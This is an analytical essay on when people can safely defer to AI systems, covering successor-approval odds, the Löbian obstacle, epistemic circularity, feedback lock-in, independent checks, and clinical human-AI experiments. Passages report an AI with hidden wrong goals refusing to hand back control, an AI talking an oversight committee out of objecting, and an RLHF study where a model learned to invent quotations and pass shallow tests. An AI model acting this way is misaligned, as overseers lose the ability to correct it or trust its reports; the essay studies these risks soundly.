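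Whether a system can correct a fault in its own work depends on the fault. A system that forecasts badly can improve by comparing its forecasts with what happened, but one with a mistaken idea of what counts as safe will apply that idea to its own work and find nothing wrong. If its successors learned from similar data, they may share the mistake, and r could be close to zero for the very errors the first review missed. Greenblatt and Clymer give reasons to hope for a higher value but have not measured it.

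Repair may also come too late. Suppose r is 50%, but each unsound generation has a 10% chance of doing irreversible harm before anyone can repair it. The chance of such harm within 50 steps is then about 8%.

Shared errors make it more likely that every approval in a chain is right. Suppose all the generations use the same method of judging, which has a 99% chance of working for all of them and otherwise fails for all of them. The chance that all 50 approvals are right is then 99%, compared with about 60% if each approval independently had a 99% chance of being right. But if the shared method fails, no later system that relies on it will detect the failure.

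The error rate may also change from one generation to the next. If each generation made half as many errors as the last, the chance that none ever made one would be about 98%, even without repair. If the error rate doubled each time because successors became harder to judge, it would pass 50% at the seventh approval. Greenblatt is unsure which is closer to the truth. He says the extra work needed to keep systems safe to defer to could be negligible, or ten times the work of making them more capable.

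### What a system can prove about its successor

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found an obstacle to avoiding these odds by proving the successor safe, which they describe in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They consider a system that takes an action only if it can prove, in some formal system T, that the action serves its goal. Suppose the goal is safety, and the system is considering whether to build a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same T. The system could justify building it if it could prove that the successor will do only what T proves safe and that whatever T proves is true, since everything the successor does would then be safe.

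The middle step is the problem. Write □P for "T proves P". Löb's theorem says that, for any T that includes basic arithmetic,

if T proves (□P → P), then T proves P

So if T could prove □P → P for every statement P, it would prove every statement, including 0 = 1. A consistent T therefore cannot show in general that what it proves is true.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves □P → P, and add "P is false" to T as an axiom. The enlarged system can then prove that T does not prove P, and therefore that the enlarged system itself is consistent. By Gödel's result, the enlarged system must be inconsistent, so T proves P.

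The first system could still approve particular actions by proving for itself that each one is safe, but then it would gain little from having a successor. It could also approve a successor that uses a weaker formal system, because T can sometimes prove that everything a weaker system proves is true. Each generation could then prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe partial solutions, but all have drawbacks.

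*Vingean Reflection* (Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, 2015) explains that a system cannot predict everything a smarter successor will do, because a system that could would already be as smart as the successor. It therefore has to trust the successor on general grounds. The paper treats systems that act only on proofs as simplified models, not as a forecast of how real AI will work.

Löb's theorem has little direct bearing on trained systems. A neural network can act without a proof, and the theorem doesn't prevent it from being 99% confident that its successor is safe. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes an idealised reasoner that learns to trust its own later opinions. In the long run, if it supposes that its later self will give a claim a probability above p, it gives the claim a probability of at least about p now. This closely resembles total trust.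 But the later self in that result uses the same method with more time to think, while a real successor may come from different training and have different goals. A developer would still need evidence about the successor that doesn't depend on the approving system's judgement.

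## The argument over independent checks after deference

Evidence that doesn't depend on an AI system's judgement gets harder to find the longer people rely on the system. Suppose the patient with gout asks the same chatbot about his health for five years. It tells him which foods to avoid, what his blood tests mean and which websites to believe. If a friend asks whether the chatbot is reliable, he says yes, because its answers agree with what he knows about gout, nearly all of which he learned from the chatbot.

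A person who accepts a belief from an AI may not remember where they learned it. In *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) describe how a person adopts a belief because of the way an AI presented it, acts on it, and keeps relying on it elsewhere until it seems to be their own. They expect the change to spread to connected beliefs. In their example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy groceries, and it suggests Waitrose, an upmarket supermarket. She keeps shopping there and comes to see herself as a Waitrose sort of person. The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often this happens.

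*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on AI and how much reliance independent evidence justifies. The patient becomes more confident with every answer that fits the earlier ones, though he has no more independent evidence than he had five years ago.

### Reading the gauge to test the gauge

The philosopher William Alston gave this kind of problem its name. His *Epistemic Circularity* (1986) asks how anyone could justify the claim that a source of belief is reliable. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, the simplest way to do this for sense perception is to collect a sample of perceptual beliefs and count how many are true. But people have to look and listen to find out which ones are true. Alston still held that such an argument can justify someone in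 believing that perception is reliable, if it really is.

Jonathan Vogel's *Reliabilism Leveled* (2000) gives an example that makes circular arguments look much worse. Roxanne has no information about her car's fuel tank except what the gauge shows. On the first day the gauge reads "full", so she believes the tank is full and concludes that the gauge was right. The next day it reads a quarter full, and she reasons the same way. After ten days she credits the gauge with ten correct readings out of ten and decides it is reliable, a way of reasoning that philosophers call bootstrapping.

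Almost everyone agrees that Roxanne has learned nothing about her gauge, but it is hard to say where she goes wrong. Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, examines her reasoning step by step. If she may believe that the tank is full, she may surely also believe that a gauge reading "full" is correct, since the second follows from the first. Ten such conclusions give the gauge a perfect record, which is normally good evidence of reliability. Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that this "problem of easy knowledge" arises for any theory that allows people to learn from a source before they know that it is reliable.

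Barnett thinks Roxanne's mistake is believing the gauge on the first day, when she has no reason to think it reliable. In his view, asking an untested source about itself is no worse than asking it about anything else. If he is right, the patient's mistake was believing the chatbot's answers without any evidence about the chatbot, not grading it by those answers five years later.

Whichever step is at fault, Roxanne's test could not have given a bad result, because she would have counted ten correct readings even if the gauge were broken.

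### Whether circularity is avoidable, and how much it matters

One reply is that people cannot test their perception, memory or reasoning either without relying at some point on the faculty being tested. If they may trust their eyes anyway, it seems unfair to demand more of an AI system.

According to an essay published by Internet Infidels, Alston later concluded that people must look for a practical justification for forming beliefs as they do, because circularity affects every basic source. This works well for perception, which nobody can do without, but less well for a source that people could decline to use. A hospital can refuse to buy a diagnostic system, so it has to compare using the system with not using it. It also has other ways to find out whether a patient has cancer. Similarly, Roxanne could use a dipstick, which *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity* gives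 as an example of an independent check, and needing her eyes to read it doesn't excuse her from using it.

The comparison with perception gets stronger after long deference. If nobody at the hospital can read a scan anymore, the hospital can't easily stop using the system, and continuing may be its most sensible option. But the lack of a good alternative wouldn't be evidence that the system is right.

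Some circular tests are better than others. *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* calls it foolish to use a crystal ball to confirm its own reliability, and dogmatic to believe a witness just because he says he is reliable. But when a witness has said a great deal, a critical listener can judge him by his own testimony, for example by checking whether he contradicts himself. A user can check a chatbot the same way. The test is worth running because a source can fail it, although a source with a consistent false theory will pass.

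Another reply is that a partly independent check still has some value. This is correct, but the value can be very small. Suppose a user compares an AI's answers with 20 of her existing beliefs, all true, and the AI agrees every time. A reliable AI would agree with a true belief 95% of the time, and a mediocre AI 70%. If she learned none of those beliefs from the AI, the 20 agreements multiply the odds that it is reliable by (0.95/0.70)^20, or about 450.

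Now suppose that 90% of her beliefs came from the AI, that it always agrees with those beliefs, and that she can't tell them from the rest. The chance of agreement is then 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 99.5% for a reliable AI and 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 97% for a mediocre one. Twenty agreements multiply the odds by only (0.995/0.97)^20, or about 1.7. She would need about 240 agreements to learn as much as before. The main danger is that she has forgotten where her beliefs came from and still thinks twenty agreements multiply the odds by 450.

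### When the AI also learns from its users

The patient's chatbot may have learned from people like him. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a group of people and one AI all trying to estimate an unknown quantity. In each round, every person takes a new, noisy measurement and combines her measurements with the AI's latest estimate. The AI then combines everybody's estimates and broadcasts the result. People treat the broadcast as independent information, but it already contains their own earlier estimates, so they count the same evidence twice, and the AI learns from their overconfident estimates.

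Let n be the number of people, λ₁ the weight the AI gives each person's estimate, and λ₂ the weight each person gives the AI's. A weight of 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value. Each time old evidence travels from the people to the AI and back, its weight is multiplied by

n × λ₁ × λ₂

If this product is at most 1, everyone's estimate converges on the truth. If it is 1.1, old evidence gains 10% in weight on every trip and doubles about every seven trips. New measurements add far less, so they eventually stop mattering, and the group becomes ever more certain of a false value. With 100 people, this happens when both weights are above 0.1. Everyone still keeps measuring, and any of them could find the truth by ignoring the AI and averaging their own measurements.

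The wrong answer a group locks in may still be close to the true one. In the model, people's errors are independent, so the early errors of 100 people largely cancel, and the group may settle near the right answer with far too much confidence. The harm would be greater if the early evidence misled everybody in the same direction. Qiu and colleagues also point out that people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group, and that fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from people work against lock-in, but they leave open how strong these effects are.

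In one set of simulations, a small language model played 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. The same model played an authority that summarised the group's opinions and sent the summary back. On all four topics, the opinions converged near one end of the scale. But the simulated people never received new evidence, so the simulations couldn't show whether evidence would have changed the opinions they settled on.

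The study's real-world data come from WildChat, a year of conversations between about 167,000 people and versions of ChatGPT. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of concepts in users' messages, especially those about morality, politics and religion. For these topics, variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches to a newer version in the data. Among the most active 1% of users, new versions appeared to reduce variety on all six measures, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

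Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops happened. Users might simply have learned what each version was good for. A narrower range of concepts is also very different from a false belief. The model shows that lock-in could happen under certain assumptions about trust, but the data don't yet show that it has.

Coeckelbergh (2025), in *AI and Epistemic Agency*, asks how AI could make it harder for a person to change her mind. He uses Patrick Bondy's example of Claire, who grew up believing that white people are superior and later learns that no scientific evidence supports this. Propagandists could use AI to target her with racist material, and recommendation systems could leave out people who disagree with her. AI could also make it easy for her to find a correlation between skin colour and success in her society, when she needs to know what caused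 it. Claire could still change her mind, but keeping the belief would take less effort.

Coeckelbergh writes mainly about social media and offers no measurements. A chatbot could also make beliefs easier to revise. Claire could ask it for the best case against her belief at any hour and without embarrassment, though she might not.

### Five possible checks

Outcomes in the world are the closest thing to an independent check. A biopsy can show whether an AI read a scan correctly, but it is less independent if the AI decides who gets one. Patients whom the system wrongly clears will not have a biopsy, so its misses stay hidden. The hospital can correct for this by also testing a few randomly chosen patients whom the system cleared. It is harder to correct for predictions that help make themselves come true. If a system predicts that a patient will die and his doctors withdraw treatment as a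 result, he will probably die, and the prediction will look correct even if treatment would have saved him.

A formal proof checker is a program that tests each step of a proof against fixed rules, so an AI's persuasiveness can't affect the result. But it checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement, and the AI may have written that statement too. People who can't read the checker's language then depend on the AI to tell them what was proved. They also depend on the AI if it can alter the checker or if it alone reports the result.

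Asking another AI system is easier but much less independent. *Stop asking large language models to verify large language models* describes a user who has one model check another model's answer and its five citations. The second model may accept an invented citation or repeat the first one's assumptions, so its opinion doesn't necessarily verify the answer. The post recommends starting with mechanical checks that need no interpretation, such as using a program to look up whether an article exists. It then recommends using AI for questions that do need interpretation and having people review serious or disputed claims.

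Even models from different companies may share errors, because their developers may have trained them on much the same data or on another model's output. In *Types of Handoff to AIs*, Kokotajlo imagines models from several companies all monitoring each other, so that things could go wrong only if they all colluded. But models that share a mistake can approve the same bad plan without colluding.

Human skill is a check only while people keep practising it. A radiologist who reads some scans unaided can notice errors that would never appear in the AI's own reports. She is less independent if she trained on scans that the AI labelled, or if she sees its answer first. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* recommends that organisations make people justify decisions in their own words. This will probably help more if people write their justifications before they see the AI's answer, because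 afterwards they can rephrase it.

People can also write down predictions or standards before they start deferring. A hospital might set aside 200 difficult scans with confirmed diagnoses and record the lowest score it would accept from any system. That record stays the same whatever the staff later come to believe. But the check is not independent if the AI helped write the standard, saw the scans in training, or decides whether a vaguely worded requirement has been met.

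An AI may also persuade people to drop the standard. Kokotajlo describes an oversight committee in *AI 2027* that no longer objects to its AI's proposals. Whenever the committee objected in the past, the AI patiently explained why the objection was wrong, and the committee came to agree. The committee may have been wrong every time, but its evidence for that is the AI's own explanations, and an AI that was merely persuasive would have left the same record. If the members had written down what they expected each proposal to lead to, they could have settled at least some of the disputes by comparing their predictions with what happened.

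### Values and long-run safety

Comparing conclusions with outcomes is the best of these checks when the outcomes arrive in time, but outcomes can't settle questions about values, and they may come too late for questions about long-run safety. A proof checker can confirm that a conclusion about ethics or safety follows from its premises, but people must still judge the premises. Other AI systems will answer any question, but nobody can score their answers about values or long-run safety. If developers trained all these systems on ratings from similar people, their agreement may show only what those people like to hear.

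People can use their own judgement to check an AI's conclusions about values, because they can think through a moral argument without waiting for an outcome. This check may fail if the AI has shaped the values they judge by. Comparing those values with standards written down earlier can reveal a change, but not whether it was for the better. For example, if someone judged her current values by the ones she wrote down at eighteen, every improvement since then would count as an error.

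Knowing what caused the change would help. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* presents an imagined dialogue in which an AI suggests an essay to a man before he makes a choice about his values. The AI tells him that reading it would raise his "manipulation factor" from 14.61 to 14.63, well below a threshold of 50. It also tells him how much AI thinking about human minds had influenced the text, that one person wrote it in 12 hours, and that the AI had to choose from a fixed menu of 10 million essays. No such measure of manipulation exists. The AI in the dialogue also supplies all the figures, so they would be an independent check only if someone else kept the records.

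A 2026 essay from the research organisation Forethought argues that people should hand over to AI systems that reflect on morality, because such systems are more likely than people to answer important moral questions correctly. Developers could test this to a small extent by training a system only on texts from before the abolition of slavery and seeing whether it came to condemn slavery. The test would be independent because people's present view of slavery didn't come from AI. But there are few such cases, and the system would still have to be trusted on questions where people have not yet changed their minds.

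Written predictions can help a little in checking claims about long-run safety. A theory that implies a system will stay safe for ten years usually also implies something about the next month, such as how often the system will cheat on impossible tasks. A failed prediction counts against the theory, but even after a successful one, the theory may still be wrong about what the system will do once nobody can stop it.

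### Taking decisions back

If a mistake about values or safety could get past every check, it matters whether people could later reverse a handover. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests that AI systems might give decisions back of their own accord, for several reasons:

- They might conclude that the handover was a mistake by people's own standards, for instance because too few people had agreed to it.
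- They might achieve a limited goal and hand back before the next phase.
- They might be unable to go further without becoming more capable or entering unfamiliar conditions, and be unable to make themselves trustworthy there.
- They might have the wrong goals, know it, and still be honest enough to hand back.

The post considers this likely enough that people shouldn't dismantle their own decision-making institutions during a handover.

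A reader replied that institutions can continue to exist formally while losing the competence to take back control. People who only review an AI's proposals don't practise coming up with options or making decisions under pressure. Their reviews may sound competent long after they have lost the ability to do the work. A successful handover makes this worse, because nothing exposes the loss and paying people to stay in practice looks like a waste.

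The reader's objection is convincing, but the more basic problem is that all four reasons leave the decision to the AI. People would most need to reverse a handover if the system had the wrong goals and was hiding them, and such a system would have no reason to give control back. If it were already powerful enough to take over, skilled people in well-kept institutions might not be able to force it to. They might not even try if their information about how well things were going came from the system.

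This is an argument for keeping handovers reversible from the start. Redwood Research describes partial deference, in which people defer to AI in some fields that are hard to check but still do the work themselves in others. Rodriguez and Cox summarise a larger-scale example, *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by Kokotajlo's team in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040 and keep the whole transition reversible. Both approaches give up some of the speed that makes handing over attractive. If Forethought's argument is right, reversibility has another drawback, because people could also reverse a handover that was going well.

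An organisation can test whether it could still take decisions back from an AI by doing so briefly. A hospital could switch off its diagnostic system one day a month and have its staff count the errors and delays. If the staff can no longer cope, the hospital learns this while it can still retrain them. Such a drill would be much harder for a government that had handed over its economic policy, and a day without the AI would give little evidence of how the government would manage for a year.

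## Experiments on combining AI advice with human judgement

People who weigh an AI's advice against their own judgement can catch some of its mistakes, but they can also overrule it when it is right. Experimenters can test whether people do better this way or by adopting the advice outright, as defenders of preemption recommend. They give people the AI's advice on questions with known answers and compare their scores with the AI's own.

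### Averages over many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together, and a person nearly always made the final decision. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better on its own, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, so on a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, −0.23 is a loss of about 2.3 points.

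In a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people working with an AI did better on average than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI (g = 0.46). When the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one study, people did two tasks with help from an AI that was right 73% of the time on both. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, less than if they had always accepted its answer. In classifying bird photographs, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI.

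Most of those AI systems were older than today's chatbots. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2022–23 experiments in the review showed no overall loss or gain, but an update by the review team suggests that the problem has not disappeared. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. People with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53. Only 171 of the results also included the AI alone, and in those, people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by 0.35.

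Readers have to take some of this update on trust, because AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. An agent built on a different company's model checked the extracted figures from another 30 papers and found no mistakes. By the 3/n rule, up to about 10% of papers could still contain extraction mistakes, even if the checking agent missed nothing. Reassuringly, the 2024 review found the same pattern, and people did that review by hand on almost entirely different studies.

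Some human-AI teams outperform both the person and the AI working separately. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people managed stock with help from a language model and a standard ordering algorithm. They outperformed the better of two alternatives, a person with the algorithm and the model with the algorithm, by about 10%. *AutoAnalysis* also found better results where people and AI divided the work, although other differences between the experiments could explain this.

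### Ignoring good advice

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays from 324 patients. Sometimes the radiologists also saw an AI's probability for each condition, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI agreed with the verdicts of five specialists more closely than 78% of the radiologists did. Yet showing radiologists its predictions did not significantly improve their average performance. Across all conditions, their treatment recommendations agreed with the specialists' verdicts about 73% of the time.

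The radiologists' estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's predictions, so they hadn't ignored it. This shift helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when the AI was unsure.

Agarwal and colleagues trace the result to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own assessment a weight of 0.88, where 1 is full weight. AI evidence that should have multiplied the odds of a disease by 10 therefore multiplied them by only about 1.8 (10^0.26). Radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although it came from the same X-ray they had examined, a kind of double counting that Grundmann warned about. When the AI put the probability of a condition between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their own estimates, even though combining the two correctly would have lowered them.

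Physicians gained even less from a language model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. Graders scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

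That comparison somewhat favours GPT-4, because the researchers had refined the instructions they gave it, while the physicians wrote their own. Clinicians had also summarised the cases, so GPT-4 didn't have to question or examine patients. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that the trial did not test why physicians did not benefit. They may have asked GPT-4 poor questions, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

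Later trials were more encouraging. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians made treatment decisions rather than diagnoses, and those with GPT-4 scored higher. *From Tool to Teammate* tested a version of GPT-4 customised to work with clinicians. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians who used it did better than those with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after theirs. But neither trial showed that physicians with AI did better than the AI alone.

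### Following bad advice

Some researchers test how often people follow bad advice by deliberately giving them wrong answers. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Twelve of the 40 suggestions were wrong, and on those mammograms accuracy fell to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists, 24.8% among the moderately experienced and 45.5% among the most experienced. Researchers call this overreliance on a machine's output "automation bias".

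Training people to use AI does not stop its wrong advice from misleading them. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a trial of physicians diagnosing cases with ChatGPT, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. All the physicians had training in AI and could choose whether to consult it, but those who received some wrong recommendations were less accurate than those who received only correct ones. In a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals, described in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, wrong advice made people less accurate than they were without AI.

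The harm an AI's mistakes do in ordinary use depends on how often it is wrong and on what people do when it is, and these experiments show only the second. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists made 5,264 assessments with an AI's help. The AI was wrong in 120 of them, and the pathologists did harm by adopting its mistake in 12. That is 10% of the cases where the AI was wrong, but 0.2% of all the assessments.

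A less accurate AI can do more harm than good even if people seldom change their minds. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample. They changed their answer to match the AI's in 67 of 560 assessments, which corrected 29 mistakes and introduced 38.

### Counting both failures

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured both failures in the same people. Forty-six physicians who treat skin conditions each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw the choice of an AI system called CORA and the passages it cited, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

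The paper's counts make it possible to work out how often each side was right before the physicians saw CORA's answers.

| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physician right at first | 473 | 48 |
| Physician wrong at first | 171 | 44 |

A physician who always adopted CORA's answer would have scored 87.5% (644 of 736), about five points more than the physicians did. Someone who always knew whether to trust CORA or the physician would have scored 94%.

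Physicians adopted CORA's correct advice in 64.3% of the cases where it would have corrected them, and resisted its wrong advice in 64.6% of the cases where they had been right. Although these rates are almost equal, physicians lost 61 correct answers by ignoring good advice and 17 by following bad advice, because CORA was right much more often than it was wrong. These counts don't show which failure is worse for patients, since one dangerous treatment may matter more than several minor mistakes.

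The physicians also did not reach a correct answer in any of the 44 cases where both they and CORA had started out wrong. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that people and AI can in principle together reach an answer that neither proposed, but reading an AI's answer and choosing whether to switch gives them little chance to do so.

### What moves people from one failure to the other

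The physicians relied more on CORA when its citations seemed to support its answer. When they thought no citation did, they adopted 34% of the correct advice they needed and resisted 92% of the wrong advice. When they thought at least one did, they adopted 76.9% and resisted 34.8%. The resistance figures come from only 48 decisions. Chanda and colleagues also did not vary the citations experimentally, so something else about the questions may have caused part of the difference.

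The physicians had some reason to consider the citations, because CORA was right more often when the citations seemed to support it. But they gave the citations too much weight. There were 75 questions where no citation seemed supportive and exactly one side had been right, CORA on 50 and the physician on 25. The physicians ended up right on 40 of the 75, fewer than if they had always followed CORA.

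Experience seems to protect people from bad advice. It did in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, and more advanced training had a similar effect in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small simulation with 20 residents. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that false alarms make people stop using a warning system, even when it is worth using, and that people follow bad advice less when they must decide before seeing the AI's answer. The physicians in Chanda's study all decided first, and they still ignored more than a third of the advice that would have corrected them.

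Making people more sceptical can therefore help them resist bad advice but also lead them to reject good advice. On Chanda's questions, each percentage point lost in adopting good advice means 1.71 fewer correct answers, while each point gained in resisting bad advice means 0.48 more. A warning would lower the physicians' overall score unless it raised resistance by more than 3.6 points for every point it took off adoption. The same warning could help if the AI were wrong more often.

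### Evidence for and against preemption

These results favour preemption as a rule for choosing an answer when the AI is clearly better than the person. The physicians in both Goh's and Chanda's studies would have scored higher by adopting the AI's answers than they did by weighing them against their own. The experiments in which people were better than the AI don't count against preemption, because it applies only when the adviser is better placed to answer than the person being advised.

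However, a person can follow that rule only if she knows which of the two is better. Vaccaro and colleagues had separate scores for the human and the AI in each experiment, so they could compare the combination with the better one. Someone using an untested chatbot has neither score. She might do better by combining its answer with her own than by relying entirely on whichever turns out to be worse.

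Poor weighing also doesn't refute the total evidence view, which is about how people should use their evidence. On Agarwal and colleagues' accuracy scale, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the AI scored 0.85 and the best combination of the AI with a radiologist's own assessment scored 0.88. The radiologists had useful information, including the clinical history, which the AI never saw. A statistical formula produced the combined score, so a hospital could collect both opinions separately and use a formula to weigh them.

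Given how radiologists behave, Agarwal and colleagues propose a simpler arrangement in which most cases go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, depending on the AI's prediction. The AI would decide the cases where it is confident, and radiologists would decide many of the uncertain ones without seeing its prediction. This resembles preemption applied case by case, with the radiologist sometimes as the authority.

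Chanda's counts also suggest that CORA's answers did not already reflect everything its users knew, because it was more accurate when they agreed with it. CORA was right in at least 91% of the cases where the physician had independently chosen the same answer, and in at most 78% of those where she had chosen a different one. (The exact figures depend on how often the two chose the same wrong answer.) So a physician who disagreed with CORA usually had good reason to adopt its answer, as preemption recommends. But she also had good reason to be less sure of it, as the total evidence view recommends, and perhaps to order another test.

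### Questions without a known answer

All these experiments needed an answer key. Where no definite answer existed, experimenters used expert opinion. The five specialists supplied the answers for the chest X-rays, and experts wrote the scoring rules for the treatment decisions in the management trial. An AI that was right where the experts were wrong would have lost marks.

The results apply to uncheckable questions only if the relative accuracy of people and AI is about the same there as on questions with known answers. Of the 219 times that either CORA or the physician was right, but not both, CORA was right 171 times, so adopting its answer beat keeping one's own. If that share fell below half on uncheckable questions, adopting CORA's answer would do worse than ignoring it, and nobody could find out by counting correct answers. A formula for combining the two opinions would have the same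 problem, because researchers need known answers to set its weights.

People may also behave differently when they can't check an AI's output. *Cognitive reshaping* cites research in which people deferred more to an AI as its output became harder to verify. They would then lose less by ignoring good advice but more by following bad advice. Which effect is larger would depend on the AI's accuracy in these cases, which nobody has measured.

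*Confirmation bias* describes a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues in which people working with an AI did no better than the AI alone on any of three tasks. The study used cases unlike those in the AI's training data, where AI systems are more likely to fail and human judgement might be expected to help most. The experimenters still knew the answers to these cases.

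## Experiments on explanations that persuade

Citations that seemed to support CORA's answer led physicians to follow more of its good advice and more of its bad advice. An older experiment found that explanations often have the same effect. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some worked alone. The rest saw an AI's answer and confidence level, and some of them also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that counted most towards the answer. For the logic questions, it was a short written argument. The AI was about as accurate as people working alone.

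People were more accurate with the AI than without it, but explanations didn't improve their overall accuracy further. On the beer reviews, people scored 89% when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But on the book reviews, explanations raised accuracy by about five points even when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see the AI's mistakes about books for themselves and so learned to rely on it less.

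For the logic questions, the researchers took explanations of the correct answers from a study guide and wrote arguments of the same tone and length for the wrong answers. Readers therefore saw an equally polished argument whichever answer the AI chose.

How much a convincing explanation should raise someone's confidence in an AI's answer depends on how often the AI could explain a wrong answer just as convincingly. If an AI is right 80% of the time, the odds that its answer is right are 4 to 1. If it gives convincing explanations for 90% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones, a convincing explanation leaves the odds at 4 to 1. If it gives them for 90% of its right answers but only 30% of its wrong ones, a convincing explanation raises the odds to 12 to 1.

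### A path through a maze

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, two of Bansal's co-authors, later proposed a reason why explanations so often fail. They argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that an explanation improves decisions only as far as it helps people check the answer. Suppose an AI says that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, the user has to trust it or solve the maze herself. If the AI marks the path, she can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. By contrast, highlighting the words "crisp" and "refreshing" in a beer review shows her what influenced the AI, but she still has to read the whole review to know whether the reviewer liked the beer.

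Fok and Weld compare 29 experiments. They judge that the explanation let people check the AI's answer in five of them, and in all five, people with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, showing the AI's answer and confidence without an explanation produced the same result. However, Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves after the results were public. In two of the five experiments, people could also question the AI, which may have helped in other ways.

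A marked path can't always show whether the maze has an exit. If the path runs through a wall, the user knows that the explanation is wrong, but there may still be another way out. If the AI says that the maze has no exit, it has no path to mark.

### Training on approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings, makes its wrong answers more convincing. In one task, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it worked and could run their own tests.

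The researchers trained the model on the passage questions with automated ratings that imitated either people judging such arguments or users of a chatbot comparison site. For the programming tasks, they rewarded the model when its programs passed the two easiest tests, to imitate a hurried reviewer's checks. They then counted how often evaluators accepted wrong answers.

| Training | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
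| --- | --- | --- |
| Passage questions, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passage questions, general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The training hardly improved the model's accuracy. The model became better at inventing quotations and statistics, and its faulty programs were harder to read but passed the tests that evaluators thought of. If evaluators accepted 75% of correct answers both before and after the training, their acceptance in the first row would have nearly doubled the odds that an answer was correct before the training (0.75/0.41 ≈ 1.8), but raised those odds by only about 15% afterwards (0.75/0.651 ≈ 1.15).

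However, the training on the passage questions had serious flaws. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the code cut the passages so short that, for more than 85% of the questions, the model could not have worked out the answer. The automated rater never saw the passages. When Chandna and colleagues supplied full passages and used a newer language model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained higher ratings while becoming less accurate. The newer model didn't show that pattern with the shortened passages either, though it also learned very little. Chandna and colleagues corrected only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluations.

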